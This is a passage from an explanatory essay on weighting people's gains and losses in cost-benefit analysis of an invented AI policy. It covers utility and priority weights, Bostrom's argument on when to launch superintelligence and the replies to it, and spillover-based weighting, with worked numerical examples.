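The ranking can also depend on whether the analyst uses people's expected lifetimes, as in the last column, or their actual lifetimes. If the analyst gives priority to people who actually die young, policy A gains $454 million, and a poor person who would die young can have a weight about 700 times that of a rich person who would die old.

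Ferranna and colleagues assume that the money value of a life rises in proportion to income, while the value of an extra dollar falls faster than income rises. The utility weights alone therefore count the life of a child in the poorest fifth about two and a half times as much as that of a child in the richest fifth. Nobody chose this ratio on ethical grounds, and it might surprise a policymaker who picked the utility weights to avoid giving anyone special priority.

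### Health, safety and catastrophic risk from AI

The same choices could determine how many deaths an AI policy may cause before it fails a cost-benefit test. The invented policy gains $7bn a year without weights. Suppose it also causes deaths, perhaps because hospitals rely on software that makes mistakes. With the values from the car example, the policy would still pass if it caused up to 1,400 deaths a year in the lower-income group, but only 233 in the higher-income group. With a single value of $10 million, the limit is 700 in either group.

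Utility weights with an η of 1 turn the $7bn gain into a $6bn loss. The policy would then have to save 600 lives a year to break even, whichever group they came from. If an analyst also weighted the $10 million value of each life, the policy would have to save only 300 lives a year if they were all in the lower-income group, but 1,800 if they were all in the higher-income group. These figures count only the value of people's lives to themselves, not what they do for others.

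For AI safety rules, the analyst also has to ask who pays. If a testing requirement turns a free medical chatbot into a $20 subscription, someone who can't afford a doctor may end up with no advice, and an analysis that uses an average value of life could miss that loss. An average value is easier to defend for a rule that makes AI companies guard against attacks on hospitals, because most of the patients it protects are not the companies' customers. It becomes harder to defend if the companies pass on the cost in prices that poorer people pay.

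If a catastrophe would threaten everyone in a country equally, income-specific values and their average give the same total benefit, so the argument is mostly about how to weight the costs. Across the world, the choice of which lives to count and at what value matters much more. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* estimates that the value of a statistical life averages $107,000 in the poorest group of countries and $6.4 million in the richest. At those values, a safeguard that saved ten lives would be worth about $1 million in the poorest group and $64 million in the richest. A company that used these figures to decide which languages to test its safeguards in would start with the languages of rich countries and might never get to the others.

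None of these values works for very large risks. A person on $25,000 who would pay $50 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death would, at the same rate, pay $500,000 to avoid a 1-in-10 risk, which is 20 years' income and more than they could raise. For risks of that size, an analyst would do better to estimate everyone's wellbeing with and without the policy and apply a social welfare function directly. Human extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and wage studies can't be used to value that.

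## Extra weight for people who are worse off

When Ferranna and colleagues added priority weights to their utility weights, the gap between their best and worst policies more than doubled. The reason for using both isn't obvious, since utility weights alone may seem like enough. With an η of 1, they already make a dollar to someone on $25,000 count six times as much as a dollar to someone on $150,000.

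### Two different claims

Utility weights depend on a claim about what money does for people, while priority weights depend on a claim about whose wellbeing matters more. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) separates the two in *Equality or Priority?* with an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to the city would get the disabled child treatment, and moving to the suburbs would let the healthy child flourish. Nagel stipulates that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburbs than the disabled child would from the city, but he still sees a reason to choose the city. Diminishing returns can't explain that reason, because the worse-off child gains less.

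Parfit called this the Priority View. He said that utility has "diminishing marginal moral importance", much as money has diminishing marginal utility. The claim about money is a generalisation with exceptions, since a richer person sometimes gets more out of a resource than a poorer one. Surveys can't prove or refute the claim about wellbeing, because it is a moral claim.

Suppose a government has one place on a retraining course. The course would add 10 units of wellbeing for a displaced clerk, or 12 for a displaced programmer who is much better off. A utilitarian would give the place to the programmer, while a prioritarian might give it to the clerk, depending on how much extra weight the clerk's benefit gets. Parfit's view doesn't specify that weight.

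The view also differs from a belief in equality. Parfit compares being badly off to being at a high altitude, where people find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone else is lower down. Likewise, a prioritarian cares how badly off the clerk is, however well off the programmer is. If an AI boom made shareholders richer and harmed nobody, someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would have to find something bad in it, but a prioritarian would not. Philosophers still argue over which view is better. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could*, discusses a case that the priority view seems to handle and the egalitarian view doesn't.

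Parfit mostly leaves open whether "worse off" refers to a person's whole life or to the present. Nagel and John Rawls looked at whole lives. On their approach, a 23-year-old who can't find a first programming job gets little priority if a comfortable career is still likely. The question matters much more when a policy affects how long people live.

### A formula for priority

Adler turns the idea into a rule for adding up. First measure each person's wellbeing, *w*. Then apply a concave function to it, one that rises more and more slowly, and add up the results:

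social value = sum of *w*^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

The slope of the function at wellbeing *w* gives the priority weight, *w*^(−γ), which multiplies the utility weight. If γ (gamma) is 0, the rule is utilitarian. If γ is 1, the formula becomes the sum of the logarithms of wellbeing. As γ rises, the rule comes closer to giving weight only to the worst off.

In Adler's example, a policy would raise Jim's wellbeing from 10 to 11 and lower Sue's from 30 to 25. Jim is worse off than Sue, but she loses five times as much as he gains. The policy passes only if γ is above about 1.7.

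To apply this to the invented policy, we measure wellbeing with the logarithmic utility function ln(income ÷ $5,000), which is zero at an income of $5,000. We set γ to 1 and scale the weights to equal 1 at the median income.

| Income | Wellbeing | Utility weight | Priority weight | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 1.61 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 2.86 |
| $50,000 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
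| $150,000 | 3.40 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The $12bn gain now counts as $2.7bn and the $5bn loss as $14.3bn, for a net loss of $11.6bn. The policy already had a net loss of $6bn with utility weights alone, so the extra weight for people who are worse off makes the result worse but doesn't change the decision.

Priority weights can change the decision for a policy with a larger gain. To outweigh the $5bn loss, the gain would have to exceed $30bn with utility weights alone and $63bn with priority weights as well. The choice of η has an even larger effect. Acland and Greenberg combined 1,727 estimates from 158 studies and got an average η of 1.61. At that value, the gain would have to exceed $89bn even without priority weights.

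### Why the zero matters

The $5,000 in the formula sets the zero point for wellbeing, which matters under the logarithmic priority rule because that rule depends on ratios. With the zero at $5,000, the higher-income group is 2.1 times as well off as the lower-income group. With the zero at $500, it is only 1.5 times as well off, so the lower-income group gets less priority. A utilitarian can ignore the choice of zero, since moving it adds the same amount to everyone's wellbeing and leaves every gain and loss unchanged.

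Temperature has the same problem. 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

| Income at which wellbeing is zero | Priority of the lower-income group relative to the higher | Net benefit, $12bn gain | Net benefit, $50bn gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priority weights | 1.0 | −$6.0bn | +$6.7bn |
| $500 | 1.5 | −$8.5bn | +$1.7bn |
| $5,000 | 2.1 | −$11.6bn | −$3.0bn |
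| $20,000 | 9.0 | −$39.2bn | −$33.5bn |

If the gain were $50bn, the policy would pass with the zero point set at $500 and fail with it set at $5,000, even though nobody's income or view about how much priority the worse off should get had changed. As someone's income falls towards the zero point, their weight approaches infinity, and the formula doesn't work for incomes below it. Hahn and Muller's five households would also be a problem here.

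An analyst could set the zero point at bare subsistence, or at the level where a life is barely worth living. Economists have no settled way of finding either level, and the two may be far apart. So analysts should report any priority-weighted result for several zero points.

Choosing γ takes judgement as well. Adler suggests a version of Okun's leaky bucket that carries wellbeing instead of money. Suppose one person is twice as well off as another. If you would approve of moving a little wellbeing from the better-off person to the other as long as at least half of it arrived, your γ is 1. If a quarter is enough, your γ is 2. Adler finds it puzzling to set γ by surveying the public, because γ expresses the decision-maker's own moral view, and other people's answers don't show whether that view is right.

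### Counting the same reason twice

In the first table, a dollar to the lower-income group counts 12.7 times as much as one to the higher-income group. An analyst could get the same ratio without priority weights by setting η at 1.42. Someone looking only at the final weights couldn't tell whether they came from a belief about money, a belief about fairness or both.

This makes double counting easy, even when η isn't taken from tax rates. An official might pick an η of 1.4 because the resulting weights seem fair to poor people, and a colleague might then add priority weights. An η estimated from life satisfaction is safer because it is meant to capture only how money affects people's well-being.

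Acland and Greenberg would leave priority weights, which they call equity weights, out of cost-benefit analysis and let elected decision-makers judge how much priority poor people deserve. They argue that combining total welfare and priority in a single number hides information the decision-maker needs. In their example, one policy raises richer people's welfare by 100 units and lowers poorer people's by 25. Another lowers richer people's welfare by 100 and raises poorer people's by 75. With an equity weight of 2 for the poor, both policies score 50, although the first raises total welfare and widens the gap between rich and poor, while the second lowers total welfare and narrows the gap.

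They propose reporting a break-even equity weight instead. For the invented policy, this weight is 0.4, so to approve it, a minister would have to think that wellbeing matters less than half as much when it goes to the poorer group. Hardly anyone would say that, which settles whether to approve the policy. Often the unweighted total doesn't conflict with the effect on the poorer group. In 16 of 26 evaluations of American welfare-to-work programmes, the unweighted total and the effect on participants had the same sign.

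With a $50bn gain, the break-even weight is 1.67, and the decision depends on how much priority the minister would give to people who are worse off. The minister can answer that without choosing a zero, which is a considerable advantage because the choice of zero matters so much.

Break-even weights can only compare a policy with doing nothing. Acland and Greenberg warn that the weights can't show which of two policies is better, so a minister choosing between five AI rules would need another method. They also admit they have "no defense" against people who treat society's good as a single quantity that already includes priority for the worse off, as Adler's approach does.

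### Risks within one life

The best-known objection to the priority view comes from Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009) and concerns choices that affect only one person. In a version with invented numbers, a patient has an even chance of ending up with a wellbeing of 2 or 8, and the doctor has to choose a treatment before anyone knows which. Treatment A adds 1 if the patient ends up at 2, and treatment B adds 3 if the patient ends up at 8.

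| | If things go badly | If things go well | Average wellbeing | Average of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 1.59 |
| Treatment B | 2 | 11 | 6.5 | 1.55 |

B is better for the patient on average. But a doctor who follows the logarithmic priority rule chooses A, because the rule gives more weight to a gain if the patient turns out badly off. That seems wrong, because nobody else is involved and it is hard to see for whose sake the doctor is overriding the patient's interests.

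Now suppose there are two patients, one certain to be at 2 and the other certain to be at 8, and the doctor can treat only one. Helping the first is much easier to defend, because otherwise the better-off patient would gain while the worse-off one went without. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that the priority view doesn't account for this difference, because it gives the same answer in both cases.

Thomas Porter (2012) replies in *In Defence of the Priority View* that the view ranks outcomes and doesn't have to settle what anyone should do, all things considered. The doctor can agree that A leads to better outcomes on average and still choose B for the patient's sake. Parfit (2012) also answers the objection in *Another Defence of the Priority View*. Other philosophers have changed the view. Lange (2016) compares two theories in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?* that require a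 policy to be justifiable to each person it affects, according to the strength of that person's claim.

The objection is a weak defense of the invented policy, in which one group gains and a poorer group loses. It is more serious for policies that expose everyone to the same gamble, which might include a decision about very powerful AI.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave a more general argument in 1955. He assumed that each person ranks risky prospects by the standard rules of expected utility, that society's ranking follows the same rules, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everybody in it is. From these assumptions he proved that society's ranking must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This seems to rule out a concave function of wellbeing. The doctor's choice shows the conflict, because following the priority rule means choosing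 a treatment that is worse for the only person affected.

Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the usual reply, by Amartya Sen and John Weymark. They argue that Harsanyi's utilities represent people's choices between gambles, and that he did not show that they also measure wellbeing. Hammitt had doubts about η for the same reason. Suppose people are so cautious that they choose between gambles by the logarithm of their wellbeing. Adding up Harsanyi's utilities then gives the same total as Adler's rule with γ = 1, and the theorem supports the −$11.6bn figure.

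This reply supports the number more than the moral view. The extra weight on the clerk's loss would then come from how people feel about risks to themselves, not from the idea that badly off people have a stronger claim.

### Whether priority is a separate view

A utilitarian could also get −$11.6bn, by claiming that wellbeing is the logarithm of the logarithm of income ÷ $5,000. A prioritarian gets the same figure by saying that wellbeing is the single logarithm, and that extra wellbeing matters less the more someone already has. The two disagree only if "how much wellbeing" someone has means something independent of how they rank outcomes.

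Hilary Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, calls this the content problem. Primitivist prioritarians treat the quantity of wellbeing as a basic fact about people's lives, while technical prioritarians define it by the utilities that represent choices between gambles. The technical version is more precise, and prioritarians have increasingly adopted it. But Greaves argues that the intuition about helping the worse off doesn't support it, because that intuition is about people whose lives are going badly, not about a scale that economists construct from their attitudes to risk.

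This criticism applies to Adler, who takes his utilities from preferences over lotteries. In *The Priority View*, David McCarthy also defines the priority view through risk, without numerical measurements of wellbeing, but argues that the view fails on both ethical and conceptual grounds.

None of this makes priority weights arbitrary. Someone who thinks that Nagel's parent has a reason to choose the city understands the idea of priority well enough without a scale of wellbeing. But an analyst has to put a number on that priority, which requires a scale. This is another reason to prefer Acland and Greenberg's break-even weight where it works.

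### Before or after chance resolves

Prioritarians can avoid the wrong answer in the doctor's case by first working out each person's expected wellbeing and then applying the extra weight for the worse off to that. The doctor instead applied the weight to each possible outcome.

Suppose the invented policy will cost 500,000 of the 50 million people in the lower-income group $10,000 each, and nobody knows which ones. With the zero at $5,000, the $5bn loss counts as $18.3bn if the analyst judges the policy beforehand, when everyone in the group faces the same 1-in-100 chance of losing. It counts as $22.0bn if the analyst judges the policy afterwards, when 500,000 people are left with $15,000. If the gain were $90bn, spread thinly over the higher-income group, the policy would pass by $2bn judged beforehand and fail by $1.7bn judged afterwards.

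Judging beforehand respects what each person would choose for themselves, but it gives up Harsanyi's assumption that society ranks prospects by expected utility. This can lead to odd choices. Suppose two people need a medicine and there is only one dose. Under this rule, tossing a coin for the dose ranks above simply giving it to one of them. But once the coin has landed, the loser has worse prospects than the winner, so tossing again ranks above giving the winner the dose.

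Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, cited in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, think we should decide as we would with full information. This is convincing for job losses, because the government already knows that 500,000 people will lose $10,000 each, and learning their names would not make the loss any worse.

### Bostrom's argument for earlier superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that priority for the worse off is a reason to develop superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, sooner. Such AI could perhaps cure ageing, but it could also kill everyone. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

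The paper considers only people alive today. Its simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if all goes well. Launching now then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%. A second model allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

wait = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m* + *r*) ÷ (*m* − *n*)]

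where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, *m* is the yearly death rate now and *n* is the rate after a successful launch.

People with different death rates should want different launch dates. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live, 9.4 years for someone with 40 and 12.7 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that people who are poor or in pain should also accept more risk, because they have less to lose and more to gain. If the worse off are mostly people who should want an early launch, giving them priority makes the best date earlier.

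Suppose half the population has 10 years left to live and half has 60. With equal weights, the best wait for the whole population is 4.2 years. Counting each year of life double for the first half shortens the best wait to 2.4 years, while counting it double for the second half lengthens it to 6.8. Extra weight for people who are worse off could therefore shorten or lengthen the wait, depending on which half is worse off.

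### What makes a life worse off

Bostrom considers four answers, all of them about length of life:

| Who is worse off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the best date |
|---|---|---|
| People with fewer years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| People who have lived fewer years so far | The young | Pulls later |
| People whose lives will be shorter in total | In rich countries, older people on the whole | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
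| People who haven't yet had a full life of about 70 years | The young | Significantly later |

The third answer may be surprising, because in rich countries the people who can expect the shortest total lives are around 80. Younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress, and people who are already 100 have lived longer than most 80-year-olds will. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the pattern.

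Bostrom rejects the second answer with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less so far.

The fourth answer compares a life to a cup that is full at about 70. It makes the best date to launch superintelligence later, because extra centuries are worth less and the young, who have more to lose from a failed launch, get more weight. Bostrom thinks the idea confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

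The study is good evidence that old people value more life, but it doesn't show how strong their claim is compared with other people's. Someone could agree that a healthy year is worth as much at 85 as at 30 and still think the 30-year-old should come first because the 85-year-old has already had a long life. Bioethicists call this the "fair innings" view. It also favours the young, and Bostrom distinguishes it from the full cup in a footnote but doesn't refute it.

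Poverty matters separately from age. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom says it doesn't disappear. Poor people would therefore tend to favour an earlier launch, as long as they get the treatments. His paper leaves aside who gets them. If rejuvenation took 15 years to reach a poor country, only about 22% of the people there with a remaining life expectancy of 10 years would live to receive it, assuming a constant death rate. The whole group would share the risk of catastrophe, but most of them would miss the benefit.

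Bostrom also gives people priority according to how they will fare without superintelligence. An analyst who instead judged by how people actually end up would have to count how badly off everyone is if the launch fails. For a 33-year-old who would otherwise live to 73, applying the logarithmic rule to total years of life lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 79%. For a 20-year-old with 60 years left, it falls from 96% to 67%. These risks are still enormous, but this kind of priority favours caution, especially on behalf of the young.

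The difference is clearest if the risk is read as the share of humanity that dies, as a footnote of Bostrom's allows. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each would be acceptable under the simplest model but not under the logarithmic rule.

### Criticisms of the paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and mostly just their own wellbeing. Most people also care what happens after they die. Häggström expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk.

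Nobody has asked the old, sick and poor whether they consent to the risks of launching sooner, which is a serious problem for an argument made on their behalf. Nobody has asked them about delay either, and some will die waiting. But a government can later reverse a decision to postpone a launch, which it can't do once it has launched a fatal system.

The models also leave out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. People with little power today would have the most to fear from such futures, so omitting these outcomes makes an early launch look better for the worse off than it may be.

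Bostrom suggests moving quickly until developers have a system they could deploy, then pausing for months or a few years to test it, because he expects safety research to go fastest when they can study the real system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds the opposite in its benchmark model, where a month's pause does the most good at the start and becomes harmful after about 16 months, because by then the existing models are dangerous. Bostrom's order could still be right, according to the paper, if stronger models make safety research much more productive.

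Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom present a reckless conclusion without endorsing it. Bostrom does state the restriction openly, and he warns readers in a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the numbers. But the restriction largely determines the answer. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction.

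## Extra weight for people whose gains help others

Counting future generations can also change which people alive today should get the most weight. Priority weights favour people who are badly off, but someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries might favour a well-paid engineer whose work makes later generations richer. In the formula for the value of a dollar, (*u* × *p*) + *k*, the engineer's benefit to later generations is part of *k*, the instrumental value of what the recipient does for other people.

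### Ripple effects

*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013) gives the example of curing a child's blindness. The cure improves the child's life, and it may also let the child grow up to do more productive work and leave the parents and the school with time and money for other things. The people who gain from this then help others. Beckstead calls these ripple effects and suggests that, if they last long enough, they could matter more than the direct benefit to the child.

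As an argument for weighting some people's gains more heavily, this has four premises:

1. A benefit to someone in the future matters as much as the same benefit to someone now.
2. Helping one person also helps others, through what that person makes, discovers, teaches or pays in tax.
3. Some of these effects compound, so they can grow larger than the original benefit.
4. The effects are larger when the person is more productive or lives in a more innovative country.

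If all four are true, a gain to a productive person is worth more than an equal gain to someone else, unless some other difference outweighs this. Beckstead applied this reasoning to countries. Rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so he had come to find it more plausible that saving a life there was "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

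That condition excludes a great deal, including any difference in the cost of saving the two lives. Beckstead also leaves aside questions of justice and special obligations, and says that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach or how good they are. He gives the example tentatively, in a dissertation about something else, and doesn't recommend moving aid from poor countries to rich ones.

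The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because people's productivity depends partly on where they work. A worker who moves from a poor country to a rich one often earns several times as much for similar work. That is a reason to let more people move or to help poor countries grow, as well as a reason to value people who already live in rich ones.

### Cowen's case for growth

The third premise, about compounding, is central to *Stubborn Attachments*, a 2018 book by the economist Tyler Cowen. Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, quote his illustration. If the US economy had grown one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. Over 120 years, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes a country about three times as rich as it would otherwise have been.

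The philosopher Agnes Callard explains in Cato Unbound's *A Strange Argument for the Commonplace* how Cowen uses this against redistribution. Utilitarians have usually wanted to move money from rich to poor because it does the poor more good. Cowen replies that if future people count fully, using the money to create more wealth can do even more good, by making future poor people better off than rich people are today.

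This doesn't mean a government should give money to rich people. Cowen mentions the argument for doing so, that the rich save and invest more, but doesn't endorse it, according to the economist Scott Sumner's review of the book for Econlib. Cowen's own proposals in Cato Unbound's *The Radicalism of Stubborn Attachments* are to spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young, and for most people to give away at least a tenth of their income. He also thinks growth and equity conflict less often than people suppose, since good education serves both.

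Sumner's most useful objection is that few policies change the growth rate. He guesses that about 99% of "growth initiatives" make an economy more efficient once and then stop adding to growth. After a century, a reform that raises income by 1% once leaves people 1% richer, while one that adds a tenth of a percentage point to the annual growth rate leaves them about 10% richer. The invented policy brings the same $7bn every year, so it is the first kind of reform unless its gains also speed up discovery.

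Measuring compound growth in dollars also overstates how much wellbeing grows. Schmidt and Juijn assume for illustration that each doubling of national income adds 0.1 points to life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. On that assumption, 500 years of growth at 4% instead of 3% would make people about 125 times as rich but only about 0.7 points more satisfied.

### Equal lives with unequal effects

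*Valuing lives instrumentally leads to uncomfortable conclusions*, an online post about Beckstead's passage, argues, roughly, that weighting people by their usefulness implies that some people matter more than others. One reply distinguishes between what a life is worth in itself and what it does for others. If two people would each gain 40 good years from a treatment, and one of them would also give other people 5 good years, treating that person brings 45 years instead of 40. This holds even if the two lives have equal intrinsic value. Calling the two choices equally good would require valuing the less useful person's life more in itself, to make up the 5-year difference.

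In the formula, *p* can be 1 for everyone while *k* varies between people and from year to year. A nurse's *k* rises in an epidemic and falls afterwards, although the nurse's own life is worth the same throughout.

*k* also includes harm. Another commenter on the post points out that an average life in Luxembourg uses about 15 times the resources of one in Gambia. If a rich person's spending damages the climate, that reduces *k*, but most attempts to rank people by productivity leave such harm out.

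Even if the reasoning is sound, acting on it may be a mistake. The reply that separates the two kinds of value includes the concession that choosing whom to save by usefulness might entrench existing inequalities and do more harm than good. If so, a utilitarian would tell doctors to ignore usefulness, because considering it would have worse consequences.

### The spillover that would rescue the invented policy

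With utility weights, the invented policy loses $6bn at η = 1 and $9.4bn at η = 1.3. For it to break even, each dollar of the higher-income group's $12bn gain must also bring other people about $0.50 of benefit at η = 1, or about $0.79 at η = 1.3, if those people are on the median income. Adding the earlier priority weights at η = 1 raises the required benefit to about $0.97.

The required spillover depends heavily on who receives it:

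| Income of the people who benefit | Needed at η = 1 | Needed at η = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $0.25 | $0.32 |
| $50,000 | $0.50 | $0.79 |
| $150,000 | $1.50 | $3.28 |

The policy almost certainly fails if the spillovers go mostly to other people who make $150,000, such as colleagues whose pay rises because they work with a talented engineer. But the spillovers don't have to be very large for the policy to pass if they reach poorer people.

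People in the lower-income group also help others, so their losses have spillovers too. If each dollar they lose costs other people 60 cents, the required spillover from the higher-income group rises to $0.75 at η = 1 and $1.04 at η = 1.3.

### How much innovation spills over

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Other people therefore got about $44 for every dollar that innovators kept, so 50 cents per dollar looks easy to reach.

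But the $44 is an average for innovators' profits, whereas the policy should be judged by the effect of an extra dollar given to people with incomes of $150,000. Most of them aren't inventors, and even an inventor's extra dollar doesn't produce another $44 for everyone else unless it leads to more inventing. An invention's full value also overstates its inventor's contribution. Beckstead notes that if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so Edison's contribution was mostly to make it available sooner.

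High pay can similarly be mistaken for evidence of large spillovers. It is evidence that someone produces a lot, but not that they produce much more than they receive. A surgeon's patients and insurers already pay for each operation, so the analyst can count only its value to patients beyond the price as a spillover. Interest on a rich person's savings is likewise their own gain, however long it compounds. The investment adds to *k* only if it brings other people something they didn't pay for.

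The gains to others from an extra dollar are easier to estimate for research spending. Brian Lucking, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen estimated in 2019 that American companies' research returned about four times as much to society as to the companies, after subtracting the sales those companies took from rivals. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers calculated in 2020 that each dollar spent on innovation brings society at least $4 on average, even with cautious assumptions. If the people who paid get their dollar back, others gain about $3.

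At that rate, the policy would break even at η = 1 only if a sixth of the higher-income group's gain went into additional research, and at η = 1.3 only if about a quarter did. The US spends roughly 3.5% of its national income on research and development. If the same share of the gain went into research, each dollar of the gain would bring others only about 10 cents.

Tax is a larger and more dependable spillover. Suppose the policy's figures are after tax, and the tax rate on extra earnings is 30% for the higher-income group and 20% for the lower-income group. The government then collects 43 cents for each dollar the higher-income group keeps, and loses 25 cents for each dollar the lower-income group loses. Suppose also that the government spends the money on services that people on the median income value at their full cost.

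| What the analyst counts | η = 1 | η = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility weights alone | −$6.0bn | −$9.4bn |
| Adding tax | −$2.1bn | −$5.5bn |
| Adding research at 3.5 cents per dollar for both groups | −$1.4bn | −$4.8bn |
| The same, but with 10 cents per dollar from the higher-income group | +$1.0bn | −$2.5bn |

Spillovers therefore matter a good deal, but they make the policy worthwhile only at the lower η, and only if the winners put an unusually large share of their gain into research. Some AI companies might do so, but if the $12bn were higher pay for managers in ordinary firms, an official would need some evidence before assuming the same of them. The official would also have to exclude from the spillovers any tax or lower prices already counted in the estimate of who gains.

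### Knock-on effects from helping poorer people

Beckstead's comparison between countries holds only when the costs are equal, and they hardly ever are. Mosquito nets can save a child in a poor country from malaria for about $5,000. If a hospital could save an American for $500,000, which is far below the value of a statistical life that US agencies use, ripple effects would have to make saving the American worth 100 times as much as saving the child for the money to do as much good as it would if spent on nets. The evidence on innovation doesn't support such a ratio for an ordinary person.

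Poor people's gains also spread to others. Dennis Egger and colleagues studied an experiment in rural Kenya in which a charity gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. Each dollar raised local income by about $2.50, and prices barely rose. Households that got nothing also spent more, because the recipients bought from local shops and workers.

This multiplier wouldn't carry over to the invented policy. The experiment brought outside money into an area where workers and shops had time to spare. When a government moves money within a rich country, the people who lose it also spend less, so part of the effect cancels out. But the experiment shows that an analyst can't assume spillovers start with productive people, since a shopkeeper in a poor village may pass on more of an extra dollar than a manager in London.

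Children may have the largest unrealised spillovers. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues found that American children whose parents were in the top 1% of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from the poorer half of families. Differences in early maths scores explained less than half of the gap, so some poor children who could have become inventors probably didn't. If a parent's job loss means a talented child gets a worse education, the lower-income group's *k* could be much higher than its present earnings suggest, because the children don't earn anything yet.

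### What inequality may do to institutions

The gap between rich and poor can also have indirect effects. Schmidt and Juijn argue that reducing income inequality within rich countries is likely to be good in the short, medium and very long run, even if only total wellbeing matters.

Schmidt and Juijn answer Cowen by questioning whether equality slows growth. Studies published between 1994 and 2014 found that inequality helped growth about as often as they found that it hurt. The study they consider most promising, by Federico Cingano of the OECD, found that in rich countries a one-point fall in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 100, went with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year. Growth was slower when the poorest 40% fell further behind everyone else, but the very rich getting richer didn't seem to slow it.

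If this is right, the invented policy's $5bn loss could damage growth, while its $12bn gain is fairly harmless. A version that spared people on $25,000 would then keep most of the benefit. But Cingano's estimate relies on comparisons between countries, so it can't show what one policy would do.

Schmidt and Juijn's long-run argument concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Inequality may let rich groups capture institutions and may reduce the trust that governments need to deal with a pandemic or dangerous technology. It may also make politics more polarised and conflict more likely. One supporting study found a correlation of up to 0.95 between US income inequality and polarisation in the House of Representatives. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two things that rose steadily over the same decades would be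 highly correlated. Schmidt and Juijn acknowledge that reverse causation or some third factor could explain part of the correlation, and they call their long-run argument somewhat speculative.

They also consider the objection that rich donors pay for much of the work on existential risk. They reply that a modest reduction in income inequality would still leave enough wealthy donors. Robeyns argues on different grounds in *Why Economic Inequality Should be Central to Strategies for the Future* (2025) that humanity can't get much closer to ecologically sustainable development without tackling inequality, including extreme wealth.

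The simple argument for giving productive people extra weight thus leaves out a drawback. Even if each productive person's *k* is high, a government that always favoured them might weaken the institutions that make them productive. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but nobody knows how large the effects that favour extra weight are either.

### Effects too distant to predict

Callard compares acting for the sake of people a thousand years from now to operating the first in a long line of puppets, each of which operates the next. She also notes that the argument can easily justify whatever people already do. A film ticket supports the film industry, whose workers spend their pay on other things, so even going to a film seems to help future generations.

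Beckstead distinguishes speeding up development, which makes the same future arrive sooner, from changing its course. His main conclusion is that the course matters most. Productive workers and innovative countries are good evidence of faster development, but much weaker evidence about whether the future will go well. Schmidt and Juijn also report disagreement about whether faster growth raises or lowers existential risk. Someone who agrees with Beckstead's main conclusion therefore has less reason to weight people by productivity than the passage about rich countries suggests.

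Someone can care about the far future without letting it settle every choice. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments for longtermism establish only a minimal version of it, and leave open whether far-future effects determine the value of nearly everything we do. For an ordinary AI policy, an analyst could reasonably limit *k* to effects measured over a decade or two and describe later effects in words.

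### Torres's charge of bias

Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, quoted Beckstead's passage and argued that longtermism supports giving to the rich instead of the extremely poor, which Torres called a form of white supremacy. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), Haydn Belfield replies that longtermists don't propose to give money to people who are rich today. Belfield says longtermists may fund scientists in rich countries, but to benefit future generations, who are everyone's moral equals and have no vote.

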